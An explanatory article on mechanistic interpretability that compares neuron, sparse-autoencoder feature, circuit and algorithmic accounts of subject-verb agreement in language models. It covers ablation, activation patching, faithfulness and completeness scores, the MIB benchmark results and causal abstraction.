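# Comparing interpretability methods by the model behaviour they predict

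## Feature accounts, circuit accounts and the outputs they share

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network and how they produce the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers inspected single neurons by hand in the 2010s, then studied circuits of connected components, and by mid-2024 were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Researchers still use all three units, so a single behaviour of a single model can have several explanations that can't be compared line by line because they are written in different units. But every explanation has to predict the model's output correctly, so researchers compare them by their predictions.

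Here, an *account* is one method's explanation of how a model produces a given behaviour, and an account's *vocabulary* is the set of units it uses.

### What there is to describe

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial vector and all earlier outputs. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream* and say that a component "writes to" it or "reads from" it. An *activation* is any value that a part of the network takes on a particular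 input. A *neuron*, in the strict sense, is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP. Pythia-1b, a small, often-studied open model, has 128 attention heads and about 131,000 neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A *feature* is a property that the model represents, such as "this noun is plural". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that looks for such directions. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

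$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the feature directions, the coefficients $f_i$ are mostly zero, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the SAE failed to capture. Marks and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, and the error term still held between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. Someone who explains a model with an SAE claims that its activations are, up to that error, mixtures of a few meaningful ingredients. The claim is about what is present at one place in the network. How the ingredients got there is a further matter.

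A *transcoder* is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate an MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train one to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, with a penalty for using many features at once. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies both an SAE and a transcoder to an image generator and changes only what each receives. The SAE reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. Transcoders support a stronger claim because a researcher can tell from the weights alone that one feature pushes a later one up. The earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is its activation on the current input multiplied by a dot product of two weight vectors, and that dot product is the same for every input. A cross-layer transcoder extends this method by letting each feature write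 to several later layers.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Its nodes can be attention heads, neurons, or SAE features, so a circuit account can use the same units as a feature account. It adds a claim about which units matter and how they connect.

### One sentence, four accounts

Marks and colleagues test subject-verb agreement by checking whether a model gives the right verb form more probability than the wrong one. The verb must match the subject even when other words stand between them. In one example from their test set, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has".

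The feature account lists SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Some features activate on the subject, "secretaries", and mark its number. Others detect the start of a prepositional phrase. Attention carries the number information forward to the last word before the verb, where a group of verb-form features promotes plural verbs over singular ones. More than 85 percent of these features also appear in the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for sentences with a relative clause in the middle ("The athlete that the managers like").

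The agreement mechanism looks less tidy as a set of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to carry nearly all of the agreement behaviour, averaged over four sentence types that include this one. At the word "secretaries", the important neurons are in the middle layers and track the noun's number. For instance, neuron 4140 of layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to produce the verb, the important neurons are in the last few layers and deal with the verb's number.

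The graph of attention heads comes from *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), which studied Gemma 2B on sentences with a relative clause. Information about grammatical number starts at the subject noun, and some of it passes through the words between the noun and the final position. At the final position, head 7 of layer 13 writes this information into the residual stream along a single direction. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP reads that direction. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which promotes "is" and "has". One head in layer 17 also helps produce the correct verb, while another in that layer pushes towards the wrong one.

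Finally, the algorithm has one variable, *number of the subject*, and three steps: set the variable when the subject arrives, carry it to the position before the verb, and choose the verb form that matches. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) start from these steps and find parts of pythia-1b that appear to perform them: ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the prediction position. (The head is again head 7 of layer 13, but this model is unrelated to the earlier one, so the matching label is a coincidence.) One of the 256 dimensions in the head's output accounts for essentially all of its effect.

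These accounts describe four different networks, so as they stand they do not compete. Gemma 2 2B is the closest they have to a shared subject, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found a number-writing head in it, and Arora and colleagues used it to compare neurons with SAE features.

### Why nobody can translate them word for word

Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, with feature A pointing along $(1,1)$ and feature B along $(1,-1)$. The two directions are orthogonal, but each feature uses both neurons. The first neuron's activation goes up for both A and B, so that neuron alone is not enough to tell which feature is active.

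Real networks resemble the toy case above, but with thousands of coordinates. Dunefsky and colleagues note that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons. A single neuron can also contribute to several features. Neuron 12056 of layer 19 in Llama goes negative on plural subjects in English, which makes it useful for "The secretaries", and goes positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so feature directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rotation is enough to produce polysemantic neurons without any overlap, as in the toy case. Under either explanation, nothing guarantees a sparse, informative match between MLP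 neurons and learned SAE features, as *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) notes.

Researchers use the word "neuron" for different sets of units. Marks and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's agreement performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half, and *RelP* (2025) obtained matching figures with a different search method. Arora and colleagues objected that the earlier work had counted coordinates of the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the hidden neurons together. When they counted the hidden neurons instead, circuits shrank by a factor of about 100 in the models they tested, and with a better search method the advantage of SAE features disappeared.

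The algorithm is more abstract still, because it mentions no components. Early in training, pythia-1b already scored 99.0 percent on agreement, but two heads in layer 15 carried the information. The head in layer 13 took over later. The three-step description seems to fit the network at both stages, so two quite different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

### Measuring a change in the output

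Each account, in whatever vocabulary, implies something about the probabilities of "have" and "has". Two measures do most of the work of checking this. (The numbers in the next two paragraphs are invented for illustration.)

The *logit difference* is the model's score, or logit, for one answer minus its logit for a contrasting answer. If the model gives the correct verb "have" a logit of 12.1 and the incorrect "has" a logit of 10.0, the difference is 2.1, and "have" is about eight times as probable, since $e^{2.1} \approx 8$. If altering the network reduces the difference to zero, the two forms are equally likely. If the difference becomes negative, "has" is more likely.

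*KL divergence* compares whole distributions. For an original distribution $P$ and an altered distribution $Q$, it is $\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$, which is zero only when the two are identical. If the intact model gives "have" a probability of 0.8, "has" 0.1 and all other words together 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.1\ln 0.25 + 0 \approx 0.24$.

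The two measures can disagree. For example, an alteration might leave "have" at a probability of 0.4, "has" at 0.05 and everything else at 0.55. "Have" is still eight times as likely as "has", so the logit difference is unchanged, but the KL divergence is about 0.45, nearly double the previous case. The altered network still favours the grammatical verb form over the ungrammatical one, but it now puts more than half its probability on other words. Whether that counts as damage depends on what the account was supposed to explain.

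### Three ways to test an account

**Predicting outputs on new inputs.** Testing an account's predictions on new inputs requires no access to the network's internals, but the inputs must be well chosen. The running example is a poor test because both of its nouns are plural, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would also continue with "have". "The secretaries near the car" is a better test because agreement with the subject gives "have" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "has". Such tests can also show where a simple algorithm fails to describe the model. By the end of training, pythia-1b gets both members of a singular-plural pair right in 94.8 percent of cases, and Yao and colleagues report that its errors fall on sentences where the intervening noun has the opposite number to the subject. An algorithm whose only variable is the subject's number does not predict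 those errors. The tests help much less in choosing between a set of neurons and a graph of attention heads as the explanation, since both predict the same verb on ordinary sentences.

**Preserving outputs when everything outside the account is gone.** Here researchers keep the components that the account names, disable the rest, and see how much of the behaviour survives; the usual score for this is called faithfulness. To disable a component is to *ablate* it, and there are three common ways:

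- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. It is simple, but zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal use, and then the rest of the network receives something unfamiliar.
- *Mean ablation* sets the activation to its average over a dataset. With as many singular as plural subjects in the data, a number-sensitive neuron ends up stuck somewhere between the two.
- *Resampling ablation* uses the component's value on some other input. The value is realistic, but the choice of input matters: a sentence that also has a plural subject leaves the number information in place, and one with a singular subject reverses it.

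When Marks and colleagues removed the SAE error terms for the residual stream from their feature circuits, the model's performance got much worse, so the named features were not a complete account in that experiment. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors*, an Alignment Forum post, describes the same collapse in Gemma 2 2B. There, restoring a narrow group of SAE features in the middle-to-late layers fully repaired the damage, which suggests that the errors held earlier versions of information that SAE features represent in later layers.

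Some tests require an account to predict what happens when someone makes a particular change inside the network. The standard tool is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from a run on one input (the donor) into a run on another (the recipient). Resampling ablation is mechanically the same, but in activation patching the experimenter chooses the donor for the information it carries and uses the account to predict how the output will change.

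Yao and colleagues tested their circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head by both ablation and patching. The intact model favours the correct verb by a logit difference of 3.48. Mean-ablating the circuit reduced this to 0.76. Patching in the circuit's activations from the sentence with the opposite subject changed it to −2.29, whereas swapping the subject itself would give −3.48. The circuit therefore carries most of the number information, in both directions, but some travels by another route. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and name a second head and neurons at the preposition.

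*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) also describes an intervention with a transcoder, in which researchers change one feature's activation, decode the change, and add the resulting vector to the MLP's output while the model runs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction they had found in English sentences and added it to the output of head 7 on Spanish sentences with a singular subject. The predicted Spanish verb changed to the plural, and most of the other top predictions stayed the same. An account in which the head carries a number signal common to both languages implies this result, while an account limited to English makes no prediction about Spanish.

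A good test of this kind also includes a change that should not affect the model's answer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds 32,000 subject-verb agreement prompts this way. Changing the subject gives a donor prompt that needs a different verb, while changing the distracting noun gives a control prompt whose correct answer stays the same.

The four accounts are not equally ready for these tests. Researchers can ablate a set of neurons directly, but unless the account states each neuron's role, it implies little about an intervention except that removing the neurons will harm performance. The algorithm implies exactly what should happen if the subject's number were switched, but researchers can't run that experiment until they decide which activations represent the subject's number.

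Researchers differ over what a comparison of outputs should settle, and four views recur. One view is that the better account is the one whose components preserve more of the original output when run without the rest of the network. A second is that accounts become comparable once researchers map each onto a shared causal model with named variables and check that the network and the model change their answers together under matched swaps, called interchange interventions. A third is that an account earns credit only for effects it implied before anyone ran the intervention. A fourth is that accounts with equal scores on all these tests can still describe incompatible mechanisms, so outputs alone may never identify the right one.

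## Ranking accounts by how much of the output they preserve

The main argument for ranking accounts by a single output score is that the score allows comparison between accounts that describe a model in different terms. Faithfulness is the share of the original output that remains when only an account's components are left running. It puts an account made of SAE features and one made of attention heads on the same scale, without translating one into the other.

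Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that researchers often compare a new method with older ones on metrics chosen for that comparison, which makes it hard to know whether the new method is better. A shared score fixes the test in advance. It also does not depend on how good the explanation sounds, so an account with clearly labelled features still fails if the behaviour disappears when only those features are kept.

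### Faithfulness and completeness

The raw logit difference makes a poor score, because a network with every component ablated may still lean towards one answer. Researchers therefore measure how far a circuit gets from that floor towards the intact model. With $m$ for the average logit difference over a dataset, $C$ for the circuit, $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the network with everything ablated,

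$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the model's average logit difference is 4.0, falls to 0.5 with everything ablated, and is 3.3 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8$.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components push against the right answer, as one of the layer-17 heads does in Gemma 2B's agreement circuit. A circuit that leaves such components out could reach 4.7, for a faithfulness of 1.2, and would then do better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain.

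*Completeness* uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The ideal completeness score is 0, despite the name. If the invented network still reaches 1.2 after someone ablates the circuit, completeness is $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$, so a fifth of the behaviour remains without the components that are supposed to produce it. This second score is necessary because a network can have two routes to the same answer, and an account of only one could be perfectly faithful and still miss half of the mechanism.

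### Taking circuit size out of the comparison

Faithfulness alone isn't enough to rank circuits, because the whole network always scores 1. A score of 0.8 with a small circuit may be more impressive than 0.9 with a large one, but the formula doesn't specify how to weigh faithfulness against size. Researchers usually give every component an importance score and keep those above a threshold, so the size of the circuit depends on the threshold they choose.

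The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) removes that choice by scoring methods over a whole range of sizes. For each method, model and task, it builds circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the network's edges, where an edge is a connection from one component to a later one. It measures the faithfulness $f$ of each circuit and computes two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

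where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0.

Mueller and colleagues wanted two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the components that help the model do the task. The other is to find everything that affects the answer, including components that make it worse. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1 over the rest, while method B's have 1.4 and then 1. A gets a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1, while B gets 1.2 and 0.2. B is better on CPR, but A is better on CMD because a lower CMD is better. CMD is the relevant score for someone who wants to know how the model behaves rather than how well a trimmed version of it could behave.

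Circuits in different units also need a common measure of size. MIB charges for edges. Including a whole component costs as much as including all its outgoing edges, and including some of its coordinates costs a proportional share:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of coordinates in component $u$'s output and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates in the circuit. This is the *weighted edge count*. If an MLP writes 1,000 numbers and feeds 40 later components, then the whole MLP costs 40 edges, a single connection costs 1, and 50 of its coordinates cost $40 \times 50/1000 = 2$.

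CMD gives little weight to small circuits, which are the only ones a person could hope to read. All sizes up to 1 percent of the edges make up 1 percent of the area, so a method could fail completely at every size below that and its CMD would worsen by less than 0.01. The ranking also depends on how each component counts toward a circuit's size. An account written in whole attention heads and MLPs has to include every outgoing edge of each component it names, whether or not the edge matters. An SAE feature is hard to count this way because its direction usually involves most of a component's coordinates. It would have to count as much as the whole component or be assigned a size of its own.

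### What the benchmark found

MIB's circuit track covers four tasks. Indirect object identification (IOI) asks the model to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The others are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a challenge part. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs each input with a fixed counterfactual input, which supplies the values for resampling ablation. (A second track, on locating the variables of a proposed algorithm, belongs to the view that compares accounts through a shared causal model.)

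Most of the competing methods estimate how much the logit difference changes when a single edge takes its counterfactual value. Exact edge patching measures this directly but needs one run per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates it for all edges at once by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change. Because the gradient can differ a lot between the original and counterfactual inputs, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages it over several points between them. One version changes the model's inputs in steps, and another changes its internal activations.

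The table gives CMD scores from *MIB* for four of the eleven model-task pairs. The last column comes from a fifth model, trained for the benchmark to contain a known IOI circuit. That column shows how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the others, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama | Known circuit (higher is better) |
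|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole components, with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

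A method whose circuits recovered nothing until the last edge was restored would score 0.75 under MIB's approximation of the area. The random row is close to that, so random circuits recover almost nothing even with half of the network's edges. By comparison, scores of 0.01 to 0.03 are very good, and the test clearly separates methods that work from methods that don't.

CMD separates the good methods from one another less clearly. Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG on inputs as the best overall. Its CMD averages 0.07 over all eleven pairs, against 0.08 for plain EAP with counterfactual values, but its lead on CPR is much larger.

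Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, although it measures what the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow. They also point to a more basic problem with testing edges one at a time, since the effect of removing many edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The two EAP rows differ because MIB evaluates every circuit with counterfactual values, which favours the search that also uses them. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that circuits of whole components do poorly partly because size is counted in edges, and each component brings so many that such a circuit can't be small.

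*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly find the components that hurt performance. These components have scores that are large in absolute value, so a method adds them to its circuits early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD. This objection seems correct for small circuits, where the harmful components may be added before the helpful ones they normally offset. It is less of a problem for a circuit that contains both.

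Later in 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop opened the benchmark to outside teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on a private test set. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a slower method that starts from EAP-IG's scores and learns which edges to prune. Its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are chosen from them. They discarded edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the training data, reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and used an optimisation solver instead of picking edges greedily.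 This gave some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 on IOI in Qwen, but did worse than plain EAP on multiple choice in Llama (0.45 against 0.09). The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.57 on IOI in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and that the best choice seems to depend on the metric. The evidence is also limited, since the combined method has results for only three of the eleven model-task pairs, and nobody compared how much compute the methods need.

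The two metrics in these tables can't have been computed on the same circuits. For IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG on inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. But if faithfulness averages 3.20 over all circuit sizes, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.20. So the same edge scores must have produced two different families of circuits, one that exaggerates the model's preference about threefold and one that reproduces it closely. A method's rank therefore depends partly on how people build circuits from its scores.

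### Neurons against features on one task

MIB mostly compares search methods within one vocabulary. Arora and colleagues kept the task and the test the same and changed the vocabulary, so their study is the most direct check of whether one score can rank accounts in any vocabulary.

Marks and colleagues had found a large advantage for SAE features over neurons in Pythia-70M, on both faithfulness and completeness. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the model's performance on agreement, while doing the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons. Taken at face value, these scores imply that SAE features are the better vocabulary.

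Arora and colleagues ran the same four agreement tasks on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 held-out pairs to evaluate them. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the correct verb form differs too. The candidate units were coordinates of the residual stream, attention output, MLP output and MLP hidden layer, and features from publicly available SAEs. They counted a unit separately at each token position. For each vocabulary of units, they scored all units on the training pairs, kept the $k$ highest, mean-ablated the rest, and plotted faithfulness and completeness against $k$. The SAE circuits could also include the SAEs' error terms as nodes, which complicates the comparison.

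Their first change was to measure neurons before the MLP's down-projection, the matrix that mixes the hidden coordinates into the vector added to the residual stream. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities with single hidden coordinates. Nothing similar favours aligning them with output coordinates. The down-projection spreads one hidden neuron's effect over almost the whole output vector, so an experimenter who counts output coordinates needs a great many of them to preserve that effect. Marks and colleagues had counted output coordinates, and MIB's "neurons" include them as well. Measuring before the down-projection accounts for the hundredfold reduction in circuit size. It brought neurons much closer to SAE features, though features still did somewhat better.

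The second change was how to score the units. The earlier work used integrated gradients. For a unit with value $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on its counterfactual, the score is

$$(v - v') \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')},$$

the change in the unit times the average gradient along the way. With $n = 10$ this takes ten backward passes through the network, and the estimate can be noisy in deep models.

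RelP, short for relevance patching, takes one pass. It computes the gradient on a replacement model that fixes the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalisation step and one factor of the MLP's activation function at their values on the current input. This makes the model linear except for one product in the MLP, between two quantities that both depend on the input. If $h = (ax)(bx)$, then multiplying the gradient by the input gives $x \cdot 2abx = 2h$, twice the true value, so each MLP along the path would double the score. RelP therefore halves the gradient at that point. Arora and colleagues used the replacement model only to choose the units, and evaluated the resulting circuits on the original network.

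This search found the 200-neuron agreement circuit, which had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The rest of the gap closed because RelP helped the SAEs much less than the neurons. It slightly improved circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs and did not improve circuits from residual-stream SAEs.

The result was fairly robust to changes in method and model. Hidden neurons kept their large lead over output coordinates when Arora and colleagues searched without counterfactual sentences and when they replaced mean ablation with zero ablation. The hundredfold difference also appeared in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, where hidden neurons were competitive with SAE features. Using wider SAEs changed the results little.

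A circuit of two hundred neurons is still a long explanation, partly because it also includes connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and pruned the edges between them, they needed about 100,000 edges to keep faithfulness above 80 percent. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Crowdworkers in an earlier study by Marks and colleagues rated individual SAE features as significantly more interpretable than individual neurons (again counted as output coordinates). An output score doesn't measure this difference, so two vocabularies that are equally faithful at the same size may not be equally useful to a reader.

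Arora and colleagues also tested the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which other researchers had studied with cross-layer transcoders. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features in the earlier work, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match suggests that the neurons were meaningfully organized as well as sparse, but because the two studies used different models, it doesn't show that the neurons and transcoder features describe the same mechanism.

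### A ranking of vocabularies or of searches?

For about two years, features beat neurons by a wide margin in published scores. The scores were accurate, but they depended on the measurement location and the procedure for finding the best units as well as on the vocabulary. The gap remained in *RelP*, which combined the new search procedure with the old way of counting neurons. Changing only the measurement location narrowed the gap but did not close it. A ranking of vocabularies by output score can therefore be a ranking of the search methods used with them, so a low score is weak evidence against a vocabulary until someone has searched it properly.

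How well a search method works also depends on the units it searches over. RelP made a large difference for hidden neurons. But on MIB's much coarser components in Llama, Arora and colleagues measured an average CMD of 0.08 for RelP, the same as for plain EAP and only slightly better than the 0.10 for EAP-IG on inputs.

The methods also find largely different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same tasks and models and compared the circuits by Jaccard index, the number of units two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.23 for circuits of heads and MLPs and 0.16 for circuits of hidden neurons. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the components in a circuit depended more on the search method than on the task.

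A defender of the output score can accept all of this and still say that the score worked, since faithfulness at a given size eventually showed that the neuron circuits had caught up. At any moment, the score ranks the best accounts found so far in each vocabulary. This ranking is useful as long as nobody treats it as a judgment of the vocabularies themselves.

### What an average leaves out

Marks et al. and Arora et al. compute faithfulness as a ratio of averages over a dataset. The invented model from earlier has a logit difference of 4.0, or 0.5 with everything ablated, and here it has these values on each of ten prompts. One circuit has a logit difference of 3.3 on every prompt. Another has the full 4.0 on eight prompts and only 0.5 on the other two. The second circuit's average is $(8 \times 4.0 + 2 \times 0.5)/10 = 3.3$, so both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8.

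The two accounts are very different. The first leaves out a small part of the mechanism on every prompt, perhaps a backup head. The second explains eight prompts perfectly and the other two not at all. If those two are the sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb, the second circuit misses the cases that make agreement interesting to study.

Averaging can also hide errors in opposite directions. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 on half the prompts and 0.6 on the other half averages 1.0 if the prompts have equal weight. CMD uses the distance from 1, but it still misses these errors if that distance is taken after averaging.

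Nikankin and colleagues found edges that help the model on some samples of a task and hurt it on others, so they excluded such edges from their shared-task entry. Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary between prompts. They built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, using the top 10 percent of units, and calculated how much of it consisted of units that recur in at least half of the examples. For heads and MLPs, the median was 88.6 percent under EAP-IG and 78.4 percent under RelP. For hidden neurons, it was 3.9 percent under EAP-IG and 4.5 percent under RelP.

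That finding is compatible with a 200-neuron account of agreement, despite the apparent conflict, because a small shared set of neurons can control a behaviour while most of the other activity changes from prompt to prompt. The models that Li and Subramani tested have between 229,000 and 350,000 hidden neurons, so 4 percent of an example's circuit is still roughly a thousand neurons, and ablating the recurring ones did serious damage on most tasks. Their tasks were also more varied than four sentence templates.

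This objection is fairly easy to answer. Researchers can compute faithfulness for each prompt and publish the spread, or at least the scores for the groups of prompts where the mechanism is likely to differ. Circuits then become harder to rank, because one may score higher than another on average but lower on the worst group.

### Circuits that would serve any task

The other objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even to a circuit with a perfect score on every prompt. Faithfulness is measured on one task at a time, so a circuit for addition could consist largely of components that the model needs for everything it does, and the formula would not lower its score. We would learn from such a circuit where the model computes, but very little about how it adds.

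Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the two parts of ARC) using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task they ablated the recurring units and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples. Because removing any large part of a network does some harm, they also ablated a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. For most tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set, so the circuits passed the usual test of causal importance.

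Then they ablated the wrong circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and $T$ is the set of tasks, the *specificity gap* for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 70 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 69 points on average, the gap is 1 point and the "addition circuit" is barely specific to addition. These figures are invented but not far from the real ones. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the average gap was 0.7 points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP. For circuits of hidden neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

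The component circuits overlap because they share many of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general role rather than a task-specific one. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This usually hurt other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, except for addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

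This result is partly expected, because setting an entire MLP to zero removes everything it does for every task, so a circuit full of MLPs was very unlikely to be specific to one task. But Li and Subramani got the same overall result with mean ablation, and many published circuits are made of whole MLPs. Their test measures the damage from removing a circuit, which is related to completeness, and not how well the circuit performs alone. Still, a component that every task needs will tend to raise any circuit's score, and the score doesn't distinguish that contribution from one specific to addition.

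Li and Subramani themselves raise a reasonable reply. Models may reuse general-purpose components, which an accurate account of addition would have to include. Low specificity would then be a property of the network rather than a flaw in the account. Earlier researchers had similarly read shared components as a sign that related tasks use the same algorithm. That reading is harder to maintain when addition and school science questions share components too.

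No type of unit both recurred from example to example and distinguished between tasks. Heads and MLPs only recurred, while hidden neurons distinguished between tasks but mostly didn't recur. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, and the features behaved almost exactly like neurons. They were slightly more consistent, and their specificity gap was 28.3 percent of baseline accuracy, against 29.7 percent for neurons. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary, but it comes from different tasks and a different test, and it agrees with Arora and colleagues that the neuron and SAE vocabularies are closer than the early scores implied.

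Tools have started to report several diagnostics. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that runs thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in a common format, reports six with matched baselines. Every diagnostic can still apply to accounts in different units, which is the main attraction of ranking accounts by preserved output, but there is no longer a single ranking. An account made of heads may lead on consistency while one made of neurons leads on specificity, and someone has to decide which matters more for the question being studied.

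## Comparing accounts through a shared causal model

A good faithfulness score shows that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, but not what each one does. Two researchers could have equally faithful circuits for subject-verb agreement and still disagree about which units hold the subject's number. *Causal abstraction* tests claims about what particular units represent. A researcher writes a hypothesis about the network as an algorithm with named variables, then identifies the units that supposedly hold one of the variables. If the hypothesis is right, changing the variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change to those units in the network should alter the two outputs in the same way.

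Like a faithfulness score, this test works for accounts in any vocabulary. In the agreement example, one researcher might locate *number of the subject* in a direction of a head's output, another in a group of SAE features for plural nouns, and a third in a few neurons. All three can run the same experiment by copying their units' values from "The secretary near the cars" into "The secretaries near the cars". If the units carry the subject's number, the model's predicted verb should change from "have" to "has". The algorithm determines this prediction, so the researchers can't choose their own.

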